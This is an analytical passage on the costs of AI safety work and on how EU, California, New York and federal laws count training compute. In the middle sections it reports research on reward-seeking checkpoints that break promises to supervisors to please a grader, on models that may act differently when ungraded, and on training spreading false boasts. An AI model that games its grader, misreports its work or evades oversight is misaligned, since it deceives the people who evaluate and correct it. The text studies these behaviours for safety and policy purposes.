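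It is less clear that a developer could separate a skill in the same way. These experiments removed Spanish, Wikipedia's biology and facts related to weapons. Breaking into computers depends on facts about particular systems and on understanding how programs fail, and a model needs that understanding to write good code. Filtering out descriptions of past break-ins could leave most of the skill in place. Removing the rest might make the model a much worse programmer, in which case the incremental cost of safety would be most of the product's value.

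Refusals are easy to add and have a clear incremental cost, but they are still partly joint with capability, because a model has to recognise a dangerous request before it can refuse it. A model that knows no chemistry may refuse a harmless question about bleach and answer a carefully worded one about a nerve agent. Filtering too much chemistry out of the training data could therefore make a model's refusals less accurate.

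General dispositions such as honesty are the hardest safety properties to separate from capability. A developer can list what it paid for stories about honest AI systems, but the model's honesty also depends on the quality of its programming examples and on what its graders reward or punish. The cost function in the economists' test for separate costs would therefore need a term that includes both capability and safety. A regulator could still ask what a particular measure cost and how the model's behaviour changed afterwards. But adding up the spending labelled "safety" wouldn't give the full cost of the model's honesty, because some of the spending that affected it would be in the budget for teaching the model to code.

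## Whether safety rises with capability or competes with it

The by-product rule would suit safety best if models became safer simply by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to measure whether they do. It compared dozens of language models to see whether those that did well on tests of general ability also did well on tests of safety.

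### Comparing models with one another

Ren and colleagues began with 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most from one model to another. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

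(B · PC₁)ᵢ.

Among 26 chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the table. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

For each safety test, the researchers ranked the models by safety and by capability, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

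Tests of general ability correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. A safety test that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. The researchers treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
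| Graders like its answers | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| It shows less social stereotyping | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| It resists prompts that people wrote to get round its refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| It lacks knowledge related to biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. A company could train a larger model and present its better score on one of these tests as progress on safety. They called this safetywashing, and recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test also publish its correlation with capability. They would count a method as safety progress only if it improved safety more than other properties.

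They also warned against guessing which tests track capability. ETHICS measures whether a model can identify what is right, while the sycophancy test measures how it behaves, which might explain why their correlations with capability have opposite signs. But two other tests, both using questions designed to make models fail, had correlations of 0.82 and −0.31. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was partly intended for research on supervising models that can answer questions their supervisors can't, yet its correlation with capability was 0.78.

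Even the choice of formula can decide whether a test measures safety. A well-calibrated model gives an accurate account of how sure it is, so it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with lower scores being better. For a model that is right with probability p and always states a confidence of c, the score is

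(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always reports 100 per cent confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is better even though the model is overconfident. Across the language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that used only the calibration error.

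The study's weak correlations don't show much, because chance alone would often produce a correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4 for two unrelated rankings of 26 models. Some of the models were also variants of others, so the effective sample is smaller than 26. The jailbreak result is best read as no clear link, but the results for sycophancy and weapons knowledge are too strong to dismiss as chance.

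The strong correlations do not show that capability made the models safer, either. Suppose every developer spent 1 per cent of its budget on safety training. Developers with larger budgets would then produce models that were both more capable and safer, even if capability did nothing for safety. An accountant who took the correlation as proof that safety came free would leave out the cost of the safety training.

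### Equally capable models with different habits

More recent comparisons also show that some safety properties vary widely among models of similar ability. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three safest, was fairly small. All three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the researchers attribute their safety to this process. But two of the three came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's safety training may explain part of the result.

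The AA-Omniscience test, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October the firm had reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, which is Argon's top setting.

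The most useful comparison is between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives them almost the same overall score at their top settings, 59 and 60. If each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, Opus would give 20 wrong answers at its October rate and Carbon would give between 4 and 5. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above both on the index and is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, but it guesses more often than most of its rivals when it lacks the answer.

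These figures don't show what a lower guessing rate costs, or whether the improvement should be classed as honesty training or product work. AA-Omniscience is part of Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes some of that model's gain in intelligence to fewer hallucinations.

### Changes during one run

Comparing saved copies of a single model, known as checkpoints, removes the differences between developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. It tested for reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary tests because a model trying to please the grader will usually act like one trying to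 do what its developer intended.

To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each on different artificial documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

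| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 programming tests, the model's preference for the grader over users and developers tended to grow during the run. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the findings don't show how often the o3 that OpenAI sold behaves this way.

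In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The project was smaller and used a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not always produce reward-seeking.

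A trait can spread during training without anyone rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track inherited traits. Let z be 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the weight that training gives the attempt. If the trait otherwise stays the same, its share changes by

Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average weight and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when heavily weighted attempts show the trait more often.

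Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and half succeed. Thirty of the successes and 10 of the failures include a boast about how carefully the model checked its work, so 40 per cent of all attempts include one. If training gives each success twice the weight of a failure, that share rises to (2 × 30 + 10)/(2 × 50 + 50), or 47 per cent, although nobody rewarded boasting directly and the boasts may be false. In a simple simulation, traits became more common if they were positively linked to reward and rarer if they were negatively linked, but a trait that never appeared could not spread.

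The boasting is a by-product of training the model to succeed. Whether such a by-product is welcome depends on which traits accompany success. Honest checking would spread in the same way if it helped the model succeed.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general mathematical account of such pressures. It predicts that more varied training with the same compute will favour strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. An earlier piece, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

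Variety could have this effect because it reduces practice at narrow tricks but not at skills that help on every task. Suppose a developer divides a training run of a million attempts evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100,000 attempts' worth of practice. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on every task, so it gets a million attempts' worth in both cases. But so does working out what the user wants. Variety would therefore favour the grader over the user only if the grader sometimes rewarded something the user didn't want.

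If the prediction holds, buying more varied tasks to make a model more capable may also make it more inclined to please its grader. Checkpoints can reveal such an interaction, but an accountant can't work out from them what it would cost to correct.

### The ability that safety training takes away

Since at least 2021, researchers have measured how much ability models lose in safety training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human feedback in 2022 to make InstructGPT, its scores fell on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the process. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues that found similar losses. Merging models by combining their weights worked best in that study, but a small loss remained.

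In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured much larger losses in reasoning models. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary model on worked reasoning, and trained it five times over on 1,000 safety examples from one of two sets. DirectRefusal paired harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contained longer reasoning. They then measured average accuracy on two mathematics tests and GPQA, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

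| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable but also much more likely to give harmful answers. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset then almost eliminated those answers, but it removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. Using the SafeChain dataset instead halved the harmful answers and removed about a third of the gain in reasoning.

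The results varied with the model. On DeepSeek32B, SafeChain cut harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent and lowered the GPQA score by only a point. On LIMO32B, it lowered the GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent without improving safety, as harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

AIME24, one of the mathematics tests, has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by more than three points. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy from DirectRefusal, because accuracy also fell from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent on MATH500, which has 500 questions. The harmful questions are a rough test too, since at least one is about a Spanish swear word, and refusing to answer it prevents little harm.

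A safety account that recorded only computing costs would omit this loss. DirectRefusal training took 0.167 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or about 1.3 chip-hours, which would cost about $5 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. SafeChain would cost about $8. If the reasoning training had cost $1 million for its 22.6-point gain in accuracy, and each point cost the same to regain, restoring the 7.1 points that SafeChain removed would cost about $310,000.

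The order of training may explain part of the tax. Huang and colleagues did safety training after reasoning training, whereas the agents in *Beyond Task Completion* learned from both kinds of example together and did not get worse at their ordinary tasks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one way to protect reasoning during later safety training, which is to freeze the parameters most important for it.

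*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes another method. The developer first trains the model on examples of reasoning about safety, then selects problems of moderate difficulty and uses automatic checks to reward good answers. The paper defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance from the original model. If J(θ₀) is performance before safety training and J(θ) is performance afterwards, there is a tax when

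J(θ) − J(θ₀) < 0.

This definition is clear and easy to test, but a developer could report no tax even after using a lot of computing power on safety. It also compares the safe model with the earlier one, rather than with the model the developer might have built by using the same computing power to improve reasoning further.

The incremental cost of a safety measure matters most for cost allocation. It includes the computing bill and the cost of restoring any lost ability. Changes between checkpoints also matter because they show whether safety and capability affect each other's costs. Correlations across models are more useful to an auditor checking a claim of progress. If a larger model scored higher on TruthfulQA, for example, the auditor could ask whether the score would have risen without any safety work.

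### Low risk because of limited ability

A model can also be safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that judgement for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

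The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

An invented calculation shows what this means for a more capable model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that is inclined to, and that gets past the safeguards. If the chances are 1, 10 and 50 per cent, with each chance given that the earlier conditions hold, the overall risk is

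0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent.

If a new model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5 per cent. To bring it back to 0.05 per cent, the developer would have to make the model's alignment and safeguards together 50 times more effective. The first model met the target partly because it was weak, which cost the developer nothing, but the developer would have to pay for the same level of safety in its successor.

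There is some evidence that this protection is already shrinking. METR, which had much more access to private data, reviewed a different part of the same report, on AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limits of its assessment.

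Reward-seeking would make such a change harder to notice. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues high scores from its grader may do well on alignment tests and behave differently when cues suggest that nobody is grading it. The developer would then need better tests as well as better safeguards, and neither would come from capability training alone.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

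Governments sometimes subsidise computing for AI developers, and whether this makes AI safer depends on how strongly capability competes with safety. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager study this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, where the firms dividing their compute between performance and safety are also in a race. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, and a disaster wipes out the prize and imposes a cost on every firm. If a firm uses Xₚ of its compute for performance and Xₛ for safety, its performance p and safety s are

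p = B Xₚ^β

s = A Xₛ^α p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the firm is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ is again the strength of the trade-off. The variable s is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one.

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that safety is proportional to Xₛ^α Xₚ^(−θβ). If a firm multiplies both uses of compute by c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). More compute therefore makes the firm safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when θ is above it. The three researchers found the same threshold when they let two identical firms choose their own spending. Subsidizing both firms raised the chance of a safe outcome when θ was below the threshold and lowered it when θ was above.

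For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is 1, and each firm starts with s = 9. Both firms then quadruple their compute for safety and for performance.

| Trade-off, θ | Each firm's s afterwards | Chance that neither firm causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 86%, up from 81% |
| 1 | 9 | 81%, unchanged |
| 1.5 | 6.4 | 75%, down from 81% |

Safety can therefore compete with capability and still improve when compute becomes cheaper. At θ = 0.5, better performance makes safety harder to achieve, but the extra safety compute more than offsets this difficulty.

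Subsidising only one firm can lower safety if the subsidy is small, because the firms still race each other. A very large subsidy leaves the other firm unable to compete, so the subsidised firm can afford to spend heavily on safety. A modest subsidy to the more cautious firm can also lower safety, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. These results come from solving the model for many sets of parameter values, not from a mathematical proof. The result for very large subsidies also assumes a fixed prize. If better performance raised the prize, the subsidised firm would have a reason to keep pursuing it.

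Nobody appears to have measured θ for frontier models. It can't be estimated from the correlations in *Safetywashing*, because θ describes what happens when performance rises and safety spending stays the same, and developers' safety spending differs. Huang and colleagues observed a jump in harmful answers after reasoning training, before they added any safety examples, which suggests that θ was positive in that case. But percentages on two tests don't show how large θ is on a scale that could be compared with α/β.

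A government that didn't know θ could limit its subsidy to the compute that firms used for safety. In the race model, this would lower the cost of safety but not of performance. It might still encourage firms to race harder, since a lower chance of disaster makes winning more valuable. Like an exemption for safety spending, the subsidy would also give firms a reason to relabel capability work as safety work.

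## What current laws and bills count

The main frontier AI laws, in the European Union, California and New York, don't let a developer subtract safety training from the compute total that decides whether the law applies. They measure the training run as a whole, so nobody has to divide it between safety and capability. But they differ on which compute belongs to the run. The European Union leaves out compute used for testing, while California and New York list the stages of training that count and don't mention testing.

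| Law or bill | Main test for a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Duties began in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
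| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | More than 10^26 operations, plus spending and revenue tests for the developer | Bill introduced in July 2026 |

The federal bill is dated 23 July and had five original cosponsors, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of the cosponsors appealed to the House leadership on 16 September (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

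Congress could also override state laws. The White House has urged it to do so, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley's guide to the New York amendments.

### The European count

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular any compute that directly updates its parameters. Refusal training updates parameters, so it counts even if the model gains no ability from it. An auditor doesn't need to know the purpose of each training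 example to apply this rule.

The Commission lets developers leave out:

- tests that only diagnose the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one, a method called distillation
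- the training of helper models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning
- calculations that the computer repeats to save memory

Most of these exclusions make sense if compute is a proxy for what the finished model can do. The exclusion for distillation is the hardest to defend, because training the original model can contribute a great deal to the distilled model's ability.

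A developer must count the compute used to generate artificial training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best. Publicly accessible data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from the rest of the internet. A developer slightly above the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its artificial data.

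Developers may choose their own estimation method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. They must make an estimate before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as the reason. It classifies the model first and treats safeguards as part of what the developer must then do, so safety work isn't deducted at either stage. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act.

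### California and New York drop the dollar test

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses nearly the same words. Both impose most of their duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

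The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, abandoned versions of a model or the permitted error. Because it lists items that the total "shall include", a regulator and a developer could disagree about whether other computing counts too.

California could settle this soon. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. It must consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple the calculation is and whether outsiders can check it. In New York, the new office that will enforce the law can write its own rules.

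Under New York's first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model needed both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The cost covered only the "final training run", at average American prices for rented computing. Legislators removed the cost test in the 2026 amendments.

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) had proposed a similar pair of tests, one based on compute and the other on a training cost of $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cited the cost threshold as reassurance that the bill would spare smaller developers. Only the legislature could have changed that threshold, whereas a state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027.

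At Heim and Koessler's rate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a $100 million run would use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computing halved, it would use about 2.9 × 10^26. A fixed dollar threshold therefore exempts larger and larger runs as computing gets cheaper, whereas a fixed compute threshold covers runs that cost less and less. SB 1047 would have exempted even larger runs, because its dollar threshold would have risen with inflation.

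The June 2024 version of the bill also tied penalties to cost. A court could have fined a developer up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. Spending another $5 million on safety data would have raised the maximum first fine by $500,000, unless the court excluded that spending from the development cost.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which became law a year later, is open to the same objection because it still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislators acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. They responded mostly by requiring less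 of developers. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 relies on publication and reporting.

### One project under four rules

Suppose a developer uses 15.2 × 10^25 operations on a project. The table divides them by activity, in units of 10^25, and shows what counts under two official rules and two proposals. One proposal, a set of accounting principles by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, would count nearly everything but exempt work done only to reduce risk. The other, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, is the AI industry's advice on measuring training compute.

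| Activity | Amount | SB 53 | EU guidelines | Forum | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Exempt |
| Private artificial data | 0.4 | Not listed | 0.4 | Not mentioned | 0.4 |
| Safety evaluation | 0.6 | Not listed | Left out | Not mentioned | Exempt |
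| Discarded branches | 4.0 | Not listed | Left out | Left out | 4.0 |
| Total | 15.2 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 14.1 |
| Threshold | | 10 | 1 | None of its own | None of its own |

The items listed in SB 53 total 10.2, so California's law covers the model. If California exempted safety fine-tuning, the total would be 9.7 and the law would not cover it. Supporters of an exemption worry about this case because the developer crosses the threshold only by making its model safer.

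The danger that a developer will skip safety fine-tuning to stay below the threshold is smaller than it looks. At Heim and Koessler's rate, the fine-tuning costs about $3.5 million. If the developer's revenue is below $500 million, its main duties under SB 53 are to publish a short report on the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer willing to skip the fine-tuning would probably do so to save the $3.5 million, with or without the law. For a larger company, whether the model crosses the threshold matters more, because the company's safety framework must cover each of its frontier models. But most companies of that size train other models that are well above the threshold, so they need a framework anyway.

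Under the EU rule, the total is more than ten times the threshold, so no treatment of safety would change the result. The permitted error is 30 per cent of 10.6, or about 3.2 in the table's units, which is more than six times the safety fine-tuning and nearly three times the fine-tuning and evaluation together. The Commission also asks for two significant figures, so the developer would report 1.1 × 10^26 instead of 1.06 × 10^26. This rounding adds 0.4, nearly as much as the safety fine-tuning.

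If California allowed the same margin, a reported total of 10.2 could mean an actual total anywhere from about 7.1 to 13.3. There would be no point in arguing over whether 0.5 of it was for safety until the state had decided how precise the rest had to be.

The largest disagreement is over the discarded branches, which are eight times the size of the safety fine-tuning and explain why the Casper total is so high even after its exemptions. The Frontier Model Forum would leave them out because no information from them goes directly into the final model. Leaving them out is reasonable for a threshold meant to track one model's capability, although engineers do learn from failed versions. But it also gives developers a reason to call a branch discarded when they have kept part of it. The EU prevents this when the part kept is weights. If the developer had averaged a branch's weights into the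 final model, the 4.0 would count and the EU total would be 14.6.

The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. The safety fine-tuning, the most disputed item in the project, is 4.9 per cent of 10.2, just under that limit. But the Forum intended the allowance for small calculations, such as adding a fixed number at each step, and gives no permission to omit a stage of training.

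The Forum also advises against counting a separately trained safety filter as part of the model, even if every customer's request passes through it. This could affect how developers make models safe. If the developer moved all 0.5 of its safety fine-tuning into such a filter, its total for the model would fall to 9.7 without any exemption, although it had used just as much computing for safety. Moving the training into a filter might be a good engineering choice for a model that stays on the developer's own machines, but it would be a bad one for a model with published weights, because anyone who downloaded the model could run it without the filter.

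Finally, the Forum suggests that a developer with several versions of one model report only the best one in each six-month period. It lets the developer judge which is best, for example by test scores. That version might not be the most dangerous, because a version with weaker refusals could score slightly lower on general tests and so never be reported.

### When one company modifies another's model

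All these totals assume that one developer did the work. When a second company modifies the model, the rules diverge much more.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The project in the table used 10.6 × 10^25 operations, so its threshold is about 3.5 × 10^25. California's SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. A company that used 3.2 × 10^25 operations to modify this model would have met the Californian test but not the European one.

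California's current law has no separate threshold for such companies and adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original run. Under a literal reading, a bank that fine-tuned this model with a thousandth of a unit would have trained a frontier model, because the total would still exceed 10 units. The phrase "other material modifications" suggests that trivial changes shouldn't count, but the legislature did not say how large a change must be to count as material. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law, which has the same wording, applies to them.

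Under the European rule, if the second company can't be expected to know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, which is about 0.33 units for a model with systemic risk. A company that used 1 unit would therefore become a provider only if it didn't know the original total. The original developer can spare its customers this legal burden by publishing that total.

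The Commission set the threshold at a third of the original compute because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. That threshold may be right for general ability, but it is doubtful for safety. In *Safety Tax*, about $5 of training almost eliminated a reasoning model's harmful answers. Removing a model's refusals might cost just as little. The company in the earlier example, which trained a free model to break into hospital networks, used less than 1 per cent of the original compute and would not have become the modified model's provider under the European test.

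SB 1047 left the original developer partly responsible for copies with small modifications, requiring reasonable care over those too. This meant someone had a duty in every case, but it also made developers answer for changes by strangers, which is a heavy burden for a company that publishes its weights.

### How DeepSeek's models came to look so cheap

DeepSeek's published costs for V3 and R1 show how much a reported cost depends on what is counted as part of the project. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the official training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The company says this excludes earlier research and experiments.

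*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming the same rental rate. This is an incremental cost, because the training started from V3's pretrained base. Making R1 from scratch would also mean paying for the base, which brings the total to about $5.9 million, 20 times as much.

V3's training in turn relied on an R1-series model, so neither figure covers everything that went into its model. DeepSeek did not misstate either number, but comparing $294,000 with an American company's whole development budget would mean comparing an incremental cost with a joint one.

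A cost figure based on rental prices also leaves out the upfront cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The rental figure is much lower because the training run used the cluster for less than two months.

Better cost accounting would not have brought V3 above the compute thresholds. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb pretraining took

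6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission could still designate such a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

New York's original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. DeepSeek's V3, which learned from R1, would have exceeded that amount at DeepSeek's assumed GPU rental price, but R1 was too small to count as a frontier model. If V3 had learned in the same way from a model above both of New York's main thresholds, the original bill would have covered it. The amended law would not, because legislators dropped the distillation rule along with the dollar test. The change avoids many disputes over which models learned from which, but it leaves out a cheap way to copy an expensive model's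 abilities.

### The FRONTIER Act's pool of spending

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses compute to determine which models count, and money to help determine which developers have the heavier duties. A developer of a frontier model is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures". It is "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. This is close to the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but it keeps the compute test.

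The spending total includes development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Safety work therefore counts toward the total, and a developer gains nothing by relabelling capability work as safety work.

The sponsors also made the company's accounting treatment irrelevant. Suppose two developers each buy $600 million of chips at the start of the 36 months, and one spreads the cost over three years and the other over six. The first would report $600 million of expense for the period and the second $300 million. Under the bill, both would count whatever part of the $600 million was attributable to AI development.

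The word "attributable" again raises the problem of chips that both train models and serve customers, since serving customers isn't on the bill's list. If a developer pays $1.5 billion for chips and attributes 60 per cent of their use to development, $900 million counts and the developer is below the threshold. At 70 per cent, $1.05 billion counts and it is above the threshold. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate that share. Regulators should require a method based on logged chip-hours, since a developer could otherwise choose a share that keeps it below the threshold.

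Including security and evaluation creates the same perverse incentive as counting safety fine-tuning under SB 53. A developer with $960 million of other spending would count as a large developer if it added $50 million of testing, and would then have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Still, the case for counting safety is stronger here than in the EU, which uses compute to estimate how capable a model is, because testing doesn't make a model more capable. The spending test seems meant to identify firms that can afford more oversight, and a firm that spends $50 million on testing can afford an auditor.

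The very large developers would also need assessments by licensed outside organisations, which would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. As with Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending rule, whether safety work counts would rarely matter for companies far above the threshold.

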